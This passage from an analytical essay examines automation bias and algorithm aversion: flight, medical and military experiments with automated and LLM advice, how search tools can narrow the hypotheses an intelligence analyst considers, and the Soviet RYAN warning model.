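To test the two explanations, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios that made the contrary evidence impossible to overlook. In one scenario, the cockpit computer reports that the first engine is on fire, the gauges show that the second one is failing, and the pilot has to choose which to shut down. The question stated how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. The averages for similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor were −0.01 and 0.04. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the flight experiments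 had failed to check the gauges, since nothing suggested that they would have dismissed the readings.

Students also showed a bias towards action in the car and reactor scenarios, where they tended to favour whichever source called for it, whether the computer or the gauges. In the flight experiments, the aid always recommended action, while the gauges often indicated that none was needed, so some of the commission errors may reflect a preference for acting.

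Trained pilots have made the same kind of error. Aviation Today described simulated flights in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, but afterwards they wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. Analysts may well likewise accept a rule about verifying their software's output but fail to apply it.

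In another of Skitka's flight experiments, neither telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one significantly reduced their errors. Adding a second crew member made no difference either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. This makes sense if attention is the main problem, because a person who has learned about wrong instructions can become suspicious when one appears, but has nothing to prompt suspicion when the aid gives no instruction.

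Attention doesn't explain every case. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses how the British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system and wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches. Despite substantial evidence that the system made mistakes, the people in charge preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft. That looks much more like deference to an authority than a lapse in attention. But the Post Office also had its own reasons to defend the system, and Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who calls the affair a gross failure of management.

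LLMs make the two explanations harder to separate. The students in the scenarios chose between two bare recommendations, whereas an LLM's draft comes with reasons and evidence that the model has selected, so an analyst can read attentively and still see only the case for the model's answer. The draft is also fluent and confident in tone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

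### Why a more accurate aid can let more errors through

If people check an aid less as it gets better, more errors can get through. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 10 cases per 100, and an analyst checks 90 percent of its labels and catches every error among them. On average, 1 error per 100 cases gets through. A new version is wrong in only 2 cases per 100, but after some months without trouble she checks only 10 percent of its labels. Now an average of 1.8 errors per 100 cases get through.

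The example assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks can miss errors, the number of errors that get through per 100 cases is *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*), where *e* is the number of errors per 100 cases, *c* is the share of cases she checks, and *d* is the chance that a check finds an existing error.

| Chance that a check finds the error | Old version: 10 errors, 90% checked | New version: 2 errors, 10% checked |
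|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 91% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.9 |

With these numbers, the better tool lets more errors through only if checks find more than about 91 percent of them. An analyst who compares a vehicle label with a sharp photograph may be that good. Nobody is likely to do as well when checking a judgement about what a foreign general staff intends, so a real improvement in the tool would probably still reduce the number of errors that reach the minister, even though the analyst would catch almost none of the tool's remaining errors.

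The calculation also assumes that she picks the cases to check without knowing which labels are doubtful. If she can recognise doubtful labels, checking 10 percent might be enough to catch both errors. But if an adversary has painted a decoy so well that the classifier labels it with high confidence, the wrong label will be among the last she would check.

### What a check costs

Some decline in checking is sensible when an aid is rarely wrong. A check is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents outweighs the effort it takes. Suppose a check takes two hours and catches every error. If the aid is wrong 10 percent of the time, the check is worthwhile when an undetected error would take more than 20 hours to fix. If the aid is wrong 2 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 100 hours, or 200 if the check catches only half of the errors.

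A wrong answer about an invasion would do far more harm than the loss of 200 hours of an analyst's time, so by this rule the service should check such a judgement even when its tools are excellent. But the analyst has to spend the two hours today, when she has other work to do, while most of the harm from an error would fall on other people and might never happen. She may therefore have little reason to make a check that is justified under the rule.

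Intelligence judgements are also unusually hard to check. In the flight experiment, the gauge was on the same screen as the aid's instruction and was always right. An analyst who doubts a machine summary of intercepted calls may need the recordings, someone who speaks the dialect, and permission to learn who the source is. Even then, she has no instrument that shows what the general staff intends. To test the judgement, she has to ask what else the evidence could mean and how likely that evidence would be under each explanation, which is the competing analysis that the tool had seemed to make unnecessary.

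An analyst also learns late, if ever, whether she was right. A student who presses the wrong button can find out within seconds. If an analyst accepts a draft that predicts an attack within six months, and no attack comes, the draft may have been wrong, or the other country may have changed its plans when it saw that others had noticed. Without prompt feedback, she can't learn how often the aid errs, so she can't judge when checking it is worthwhile. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, noticing a failure brings attention back to the raw evidence, but an analyst might go years without noticing one.

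Many researchers had thought that automation bias occurred only when people were doing several things at once, as in the flight experiment. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's systematic review of 40 studies, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2016), also found it in people with a single task. Those tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was hard to verify. Intelligence assessment resembles these tasks in both respects, so giving analysts fewer tasks would probably not be enough to protect them. Lyell and Coiera acknowledge that few of the studies tested the bias against a control group for statistical significance, and that only six concerned health care.

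People are also more likely to accept automated advice when correcting it takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong engaged less with the task and accepted more incorrect suggestions than those who only had to flag the error. An analyst who rejects a drafted key judgement has to write another one and defend it, which is much more work than correcting an annotation.

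### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine is closer to intelligence analysis than aviation is, because a doctor weighs incomplete evidence for several possible explanations. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias comes from a 2023 study of mammography by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that the scores came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

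Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when an automated suggestion was correct, and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones.

These gaps are between results with good advice and results with bad advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Anyone who copied every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have got 70 percent right. If the reported percentages applied to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62 percent right and the very experienced ones about 71 percent. The inexperienced radiologists rejected some good suggestions and caught few of the bad ones, while the very experienced ones corrected just about enough bad suggestions to make up for the good ones they rejected. Experience helped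 a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the cases with bad advice. The study is three years old, and a product that was wrong on 30 percent of mammograms would be unlikely to reach a clinic.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, wrong recommendations from an AI system reduced accuracy significantly below what the professionals achieved without it. It also reports that correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely. That figure probably refers to the odds, since the probability could rise tenfold only if fewer than one in ten had been right without the advice.

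In a randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult an LLM's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second. Trained physicians can therefore adopt an LLM's errors even when they are free to ignore it. The course may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

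*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from an LLM significantly improved the performance of less experienced physicians, but not that of specialists. Biased responses from the model removed much of the benefit, and longer reasoning did not correct them. A list of possible diagnoses is the medical counterpart of an analyst's list of hypotheses. The less experienced physicians, who gained the most from the lists, were probably also the least able to notice when the right diagnosis was missing.

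Physicians can also make too little use of good automated advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to the LLM GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement. These results suggest that professionals do not simply obey machines, and that the same people may trust an LLM too much on one case and too little on the next.

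In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), a review of 35 studies, Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti found that explanations of automated advice can make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or misleading can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti found more promise in getting people to put effort into verification, as the attention account would predict. An aid's explanation gives the analyst more of its output to read and may leave her no closer to the raw evidence.

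### When deference is justified

Counting how often people followed wrong advice isn't enough to establish that they relied on it too much. In the flight experiment, a student who obeyed every instruction and ignored the gauges would have got 88 of the 100 events right, more than the unaided students managed by watching carefully. Following a good aid is rational even though it is sometimes wrong. The aided students' mistake was following it without checking the gauges, which were always right and took only a glance to read. By checking them, the students could have kept the aid's benefits and avoided many of its errors.

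To distinguish justified reliance from bias, researchers need to know how often a person follows correct advice and how often she follows wrong advice. Suppose two analysts receive drafted judgements from an LLM. The first accepts 95 percent of the correct drafts and 90 percent of the wrong ones. The second accepts 85 percent of the correct drafts and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose also, generously, that an analyst who rejects a wrong draft finds the right answer, and that one who rejects a correct draft ends up wrong.

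If the LLM is right 70 percent of the time, the first analyst is right in about 70 percent of cases and the second in about 80 percent. If the LLM is right 95 percent of the time, the first analyst is right in 91 percent of cases and the second in 84 percent. They do equally well when the LLM is right about 86 percent of the time. Above that level, the first analyst, who barely questions her software, is right more often, and a manager who looked only at accuracy would promote her.

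But the second analyst still catches 70 percent of the wrong drafts, against 10 percent for the first. If one of those drafts misidentifies an invasion as an exercise, the service may need her more than her colleague, despite her lower score. The service could hardly learn this from its ordinary records, because it would need to know which drafts were wrong. It could wait for events to show which were wrong, or it could plant errors, as Dratsch and Qazi did.

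## Experiments with military personnel

Four studies come closer to intelligence work than the cockpit and hospital experiments do. Participants received information from an automated aid and had to identify aircraft, or decide whether to open fire or approve a strike. Three studies tested cadets or other military personnel, and one tested civilians. Some people followed wrong advice, Israeli personnel trusted a machine less than a human officer, and Australian cadets seem to have ignored the machine. Much of the apparent contradiction between these results comes from differences in the tasks and in what the researchers counted as a mistake.

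### Civilians identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

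In each of the ten rounds, participants first gave their own answer. They then usually received a recommendation from a "team member" and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so about half were wrong.

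Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Overall, they did not defer more to the AI than to the human analyst. They deferred somewhat more to the human when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, and more to the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how reliance on AI depends on what people know about it. They expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to overestimate it, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. To test this, they scored each participant from 0 to 1 on a combination of knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. After AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 percent at the lowest score, rose to 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent at the highest score.

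The data support the rise in reliance better than the fall. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, while the coefficients that Horowitz and Kahn report put the peak of the curve at about 0.42. The coefficients give 16 percent only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest scores anyone reached, the figure is about 19 percent, nearly the same as for people with no background. The simple averages peak earlier, near the average score of 0.22, so it isn't clear where reliance starts to fall. Intelligence analysts who work with AI every day would mostly score at the high end, where there is the least data.

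Changing an answer is also not always a sign of automation bias, since the change may correct a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn found that among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. This is better evidence than the curve that background helps people use advice well, because it reflects whether the advice was right.

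Most participants also had good reason to want help, since they got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing. Those who did worst in practice deferred most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. People with perfect scores also paid more attention to how well tested the AI was, changing their answers about 20 percent of the time when it was well tested and 16 percent when it was not. People who did badly in practice deferred at much the same rate either way. Being good at the task may therefore help people judge how far to trust an AI, as well as make them less dependent on it.

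### West Point cadets and matched civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main comparison covered only AI advice and only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation.

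Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. These rates understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they are calculated over all the trials, including those in which the algorithm was right. About half of the advice was wrong, so counting only the trials with wrong advice roughly doubles both rates.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
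| Times a participant followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of the trials with wrong advice, assuming half were wrong | about 8% | about 18% |

Kahn and colleagues also pooled 870 trials from the two groups in which the AI advice was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice accuracy, AI background and attitudes to AI. The adjusted error rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, almost the same as the unadjusted rates. The cadets made only 20 of these errors, so their rate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 percent. But that interval is still entirely below the civilians', which runs from 15.0 to 21.3 percent.

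The cadets probably had more opportunities than the civilians to make the error, since wrong advice can turn a right answer into a wrong one only if the person started with the right answer. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the civilians.

The cadets also considered how well the researchers said the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made little difference. Agencies should want their analysts to give more weight to better-tested tools, as the cadets did. The civilians hardly distinguished between well-tested and untested advisers.

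### A doubtful figure for aversion

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. They say they looked at trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials seems too large for that.

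The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the experiment's nine conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 524 easier trials with advice. Since the algorithm was right half the time at random, it should have contradicted the cadets in about half of them, or 262. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so they probably included the trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet.

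About 258 of the 516 trials would have had correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 of those as rejections. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in almost nine out of ten of those trials, on a task where they had got 77 percent right during practice. Far more likely, the cadet already had the right answer in most of these trials and kept it when the algorithm gave the same answer. If so, the 44 percent figure is very weak evidence of aversion.

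Keeping an answer when the algorithm really disagrees is also ambiguous, because, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, a participant may be confident in her answer rather than distrustful of the algorithm. In this experiment, that confidence would usually have been justified. The algorithm was right half the time, so a cadet who was right three-quarters of the time would have done better by ignoring it completely than by always obeying it. She couldn't have known this, because the researchers told her how well tested the algorithm was but not how often it was right.

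Aversion can still be harmful. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. However, their experiment doesn't establish how common such rejections are.

### Whether training explains the difference

Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the West Point result suggests that training military personnel to resist automation bias could be effective. This is plausible because cadets learn about AI and about making decisions under pressure. But the two groups differed in several other ways that could explain the gap.

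The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became ordinary tools in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but the experiment tests what people do after an algorithm disagrees with them, and their experience of algorithms could well affect that. The civilians also came from nine countries, and 43 percent were men, compared with 72 percent of the cadets. The cadets were volunteers, recruited through an email from the course director that offered a small bonus in the course. Fewer than half of the 529 who were emailed completed the survey.

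The difference in skill is probably the most serious problem. Someone who is good at identifying aircraft has less reason to change her answer, whatever she has learned about AI. The researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, but five rounds with two possible answers are a crude measure of skill. Someone guessing at random has a nearly one-in-five chance of getting at least four right.

The same analysis also gives little support to the idea that AI knowledge explains the difference. The cadets scored much higher on AI background, but these scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. Something about West Point may still protect its cadets, perhaps their military training or how the academy selects them. An academy could find out whether the training helps by giving it to a random half of its cadets and testing both halves.

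Such a test would also need to include omission errors. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to classify every aircraft before seeing the algorithm's output, so they could not overlook one because the algorithm had not flagged it. In Skitka's flight experiments, explaining both kinds of error reduced only commission errors. A training course could therefore improve results on the aircraft task without helping an analyst whose triage tool never shows her the important call.

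### Israeli personnel and a targeting system

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), found distrust of AI. It describes two experiments that Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system that a military uses to help choose targets. The project's web page, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a plan to give participants intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts and see whether they deferred more to one than the other.

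In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The gap was larger when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians or their property. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is one study with "clear limitations". He doesn't give the size of the gap in the essay, so it is hard to tell whether the preference for human sources would change many decisions.

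More information about the target reduced distrust of the AI. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), features that explain the AI's recommendation reduced aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap in trust between human and AI sources. Closing that gap is an improvement only if the AI's information deserves as much trust as the officers', since explanations can also make people accept bad advice.

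The gap in approval rates could likewise reflect either algorithm aversion or good sense. Comparing the rates can show that people treat two sources differently, but not which source they should have believed.

Refusing to approve a strike is also an unusual way to reject a machine's advice, because it is the cautious choice. Someone who worries about killing civilians and someone who distrusts the software will both refuse. In a warning problem, caution and distrust can lead to opposite choices. If a forecasting tool indicates that the brigades at the border are preparing to attack, an analyst who distrusts the tool will play down the warning, while one who fears a surprise attack will pass it on. The Israeli result therefore doesn't show that analysts will become more sceptical of their tools whenever the stakes are high.

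The experiment may also be a poor guide to what officers do when recommendations keep arriving. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a traditional process identifies 100 targets in a year and an AI system generates 50 in a day. An officer who has to review all 50 in an eight-hour shift has less than ten minutes for each. She may distrust a recommendation when she can think about a single strike, but that distrust may not last until the fortieth. Press reports of very quick approvals in Gaza, some of which Kahn and colleagues think were probably wrong, describe this kind of rapid, repeated review.

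### Australian cadets and labelled video

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, reports that the aid made no detectable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to imagine operating a remote gun to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person approached or walked past a friendly soldier. The person might carry a rifle, a camera or a phone. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

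The researchers added boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software to some clips and left the rest unlabelled. Some of the labels were correct and others incorrect. The trainees' decisions were not measurably better with correct labels or worse with incorrect ones. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they saw for themselves enough to give the labels no significant weight.

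This result is a reason not to assume that people will pay attention to an aid, but it can't rule out a modest effect. If the 972 decisions were evenly divided among correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels, and trainees without labels decided correctly 85 percent of the time, then by a rough calculation the study had a good chance of detecting only a change of about eight percentage points or more. West Point cadets followed wrong advice in about 8 percent of the trials where they received it, so the study might have missed even an effect of that size.

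The labels also gave trainees less guidance than a recommendation would have. A label might identify an object as a gun, but the trainee still had to judge whether the person holding it meant to attack. Software that labeled the person "hostile" might have had more influence, because the trainees' orders were to decide whether the person was hostile.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Sample | Task | Time pressure | Error measured | Result |
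|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identify an aircraft, then reconsider after advice | 10 or 7 seconds | Mainly changes of answer, whether or not the advice was right | 23% of answers changed; AI background had a non-linear effect |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets and 702 civilians | The same | The same | Following wrong AI advice; keeping an answer when AI advice was right | Cadets followed 8.3% of wrong advice, civilians 18.2% (adjusted); aversion unclear |
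| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Decide on a strike using a replica targeting system | None mentioned in the abstract | Difference in approval between AI and human sources | Less trust in AI, especially when expected civilian harm was high |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire while watching video | Clips of about 20 seconds | Wrong decisions with correct, incorrect or no labels | No detectable effect |

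How much the participants could see for themselves probably explains part of the difference. The Australian trainees could watch the person's hands, so a label added little to what they already knew. The Israeli participants had to rely on intelligence that someone or something else had gathered, so it made sense for them to care about its source, and to care less once they had more detail. Intelligence analysts are usually in the same position as the Israeli participants, because they read reports of calls they did not hear, in languages they may not speak.

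The aircraft experiments also made people give an answer before they saw any advice. A cadet who has just decided that an aircraft is friendly has to change her mind to follow an algorithm that disagrees, but an analyst who opens a machine's draft of a key judgement may not have formed a judgement of her own yet. The 8 percent error rate at West Point could therefore underestimate the error rate when people see the machine's answer first. None of the four studies compared the two orders, although this would be an easy experiment to run.

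Participants also had little chance to learn to rely on the aid. The aircraft experiments had ten rounds with an adviser that was wrong half the time, and the Australian experiment had 12 clips, so neither provided the long period without problems that leads to complacency in Parasuraman and Manzey's account. These experiments show more about how people treat a tool that is new to them than about how they will treat it after a year of good results. Intelligence services want to know about the latter, and the little evidence available suggests that people would rely on the tool more.

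The same officer could ignore a label on a clear video, distrust an AI's case for a strike, and accept an AI's summary of reports she has no time to read. Averaging the four results therefore would not show that military personnel trust AI about the right amount.

### What none of the experiments tests

In all four studies, participants chose between two actions or answers that the researchers had supplied, such as whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, or whether to shoot or hold fire. An analyst trying to explain why brigades have moved to the border is not given a list of possible explanations. If neither she nor her software lists a bluff as a possibility, her assessment may fail because of that omission, but the omission cannot be recorded as a case of following wrong advice.

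The tasks were also short and separate, so a mistake in one round did not affect the next. But in intelligence assessment, a label that an analyst accepts can become evidence for a later judgement. In the border example, if a classifier had mistaken ordinary supply tents for field hospitals, accepting that one label would have nearly tripled the estimated probability of an attack, and the analyst would have used this inflated estimate as the starting point for interpreting every later report.

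The participants in these experiments also didn't face an opponent who was trying to exploit the software. The researchers who planted wrong advice varied it without targeting each participant's weaknesses. A government that wants to hide an invasion would look for ways to fool the software and the analyst at the same time, so an analyst who catches most random errors might catch very few that an adversary has planned.

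Finally, participants made their decisions alone. A real analyst has colleagues who may have used the same tool, and a commander or supervisor who may want an answer quickly or already favour one. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can also cause over-reliance by ordering its people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual is biased. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. In such a study, a cadet would have to reject the algorithm's answer in front of the officer who had told her to use it.

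## How automated tools narrow the hypotheses considered

In the experiments on aircraft and targets, participants accepted or rejected a recommendation. In an intelligence assessment, an automated aid can influence the result much earlier, through the question the analyst types, the reports the software retrieves, the warning signs it scores and the draft it writes. If an explanation drops out at one of these steps, a colleague will find little trace of it.

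### The question and the search

In the border example, the analyst might start by asking a search tool for everything on the neighbour's autumn exercise. This is sensible because the army holds exercises most years. But a rail yard report about ammunition wagons may not mention an exercise, so the tool is unlikely to return it.

*Breaking Past AI's Confirmation Bias* (Shea, 2021) argues that most of the software analysts use is good at finding more support for an analyst's first idea but does little to find evidence against it. Shea is a data scientist at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government. A search engine returns documents that match the analyst's query, and a recommendation engine offers documents similar to those she already has. An image classifier finds the kinds of object that someone labelled in its training data.

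His example is an analyst who receives a lead that a country is using a chemical agent in a new weapon. She gradually collects solid evidence that it is. Before writing her report, she looks for signs that the country bought the chemical for another purpose. She finds none, but can't tell whether none exist or she searched in the wrong place. Evidence of a peaceful use might be in trade reports about farming or dyes, which share few words with reports about weapons.

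Shea bases this argument on experience, not an experiment. It is more convincing for recommendation engines than for ordinary search. A search engine will find evidence against a hypothesis if the analyst asks for it in the right words, so much of the bias comes from her query. A recommendation engine chooses what to show her based on what she has already collected, so an early lean towards one explanation can grow stronger without any further decision on her part.

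One remedy is to have software group a large set of documents by the words they use, which may reveal topics the analyst had not thought of. Shea himself points out that nobody can group every document a service holds, so the analyst has to choose a set, usually with a query. If the set leaves out the ammunition report, grouping the other documents won't reveal it.

### What two missing reports do to the estimate

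Suppose the tool shows the analyst the troop movement and the announced exercise, but ranks the reports about field hospitals and ammunition so low that she never reaches them. With the same invented numbers as before, the product is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336 for an exercise, 0.108 for an attack and 0.054 for a bluff. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 67.5 percent for an exercise, 21.7 percent for an attack and 10.8 percent for a bluff. With all four items, the probability of an attack was 85.9 percent.

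This calculation assumes that the analyst treats the missing items as no information. She might instead conclude from the lack of reports that the hospitals have not moved and the army has not drawn ammunition. Heuer encourages this reasoning in his second step, which counts missing evidence against a hypothesis that predicts it. If she follows that advice here, the estimated chance of an attack falls to 2.3 percent.

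| What the analyst sees and assumes | Exercise | Attack | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four items | 9.5% | 85.9% | 4.6% |
| Two items, and the gap means nothing | 67.5% | 21.7% | 10.8% |
| Two items, and the tool shows half of such reports | 77.5% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| Two items, and the other two events did not happen | 86.8% | 2.3% | 10.9% |

The third row is a compromise. If *L* is the likelihood of an item and *s* is the chance that the tool would show her a report of it, the chance that she sees no report is 1 − *s* × *L*. For the hospitals item under the attack hypothesis, with *s* at one half, that is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. To set *s* properly, she would need to know how often the tool finds reports of that kind. She could not get this from a supplier's overall accuracy figure, because the tool may do well on routine military traffic and badly on notes from rail yards.

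Heuer's advice to consider the absence of evidence is sound when the analyst has searched well. But if a tool hides relevant reports, an analyst who reasons carefully from their absence ends up further from the right answer than one who ignores that absence.

Her supervisor may not find the mistake either, because the draft cites two accurate reports and its conclusion follows from them. To find the other two reports, the supervisor would have to run a different search, and nothing in the draft suggests one. Another agency with its own source in the hospitals could still object. These numbers illustrate how much filtering could matter, but not how often real search tools filter out decisive reports.

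### RYAN, a computer model and a list of warning signs

The Soviet Union's RYAN programme (a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", written VRYAN in some sources) was a warning system designed around one hypothesis, that the West was preparing to strike first. It combined a computer model of Soviet and American power with a worldwide search for signs of those preparations.

Much of what is public about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret review by the American President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. Its account of the model often uses the word "reportedly", and the government blacked out many of the sources before releasing the review in 2015, so the details below are less certain than their precision suggests.

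The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. Its analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model used 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, and about 200 employees kept it up to date. It scored Soviet power on a scale that set American power at 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, though they preferred 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, is said to have received monthly reports from the model.

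The model would have given a score of 45 whether or not American leaders planned to attack, so the score was not evidence of their intent or, in Heuer's terms, not diagnostic. The KGB had assumed from the start that weakness invites attack. If so, a low score should raise the prior probability of an attack, but the model could not test that assumption. The data also included the Soviet state budget, labour force and currency reserves, so a bad year for the Soviet economy could have moved the score closer to the danger line when nothing had changed in Washington.

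The model may have been accurate about what it measured. The board approximated it with American simulations and estimated that Soviet forces surviving a surprise attack could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. A scoring tool can therefore measure vulnerability accurately and still mislead people who read it as a measure of the enemy's intentions.

The search for warning signs narrowed the question in a different way. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a historical study for the CIA, relies on the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky for much of this story. Gordievsky said that KGB stations abroad received their first RYAN instructions in November 1981, and that in January 1982 headquarters told those on alert to give the work high priority in their annual plans. Another former officer, Yuri Shvets, wrote that the programme took up an inordinate amount of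 time and that its reports went into the Politburo's daily briefing books.

East German files contain a later list of signs, *Indicators to recognize adversarial preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack* (1984), which the Wilson Center published in translation. It covers political and military activity, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Strategic Study India (2014), a blog that reposted an essay on these files, gives the number of signs as 292.

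An officer who found one of the signs had more to show for his time on a priority task than one who found nothing. This incentive would have favoured confirmation even if nobody had lied. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) describes the usual historical account, in which RYAN may have created a vicious circle, with a fearful Kremlin asking for signs that confirmed its fears.

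A long list can produce this effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of the 292 signs has a 2 percent chance of appearing in a peaceful month, independently of the others. Officers would find about six signs in an average month, and at least one in 99.7 percent of months. If real preparations for an attack gave each sign a 20 percent chance of appearing, officers would find about 58, so finding only six would be strong evidence against an attack. But if headquarters received the six signs without the 286 negative results, it could easily take them as a warning.

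American warning analysts had the opposite problem, because their list of indicators left things out. Double agents had revealed that Warsaw Pact intelligence services were changing what they collected in response to their leaders' fears. According to the board, nobody linked this information to the American warning system's list of key indicators. An automated tool that scored only the listed indicators would also have missed it.

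### Did Soviet leaders believe the output?

In 1984, two American intelligence estimates judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and that their statements to the contrary were propaganda. The board disagreed six years later, concluding that key members of the Soviet leadership had genuinely believed the United States was seeking a superiority that might lead to a sudden nuclear attack. Fischer also thinks genuine fear is closer to the truth than disinformation. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, published the review and said it showed the war scare was real (2015). Other documents it has published suggest that some Soviet leaders were not afraid and exaggerated the danger, partly to stop the deployment of American missiles in Europe. An earlier collection from the archive suggests that both fear and posturing were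 present.

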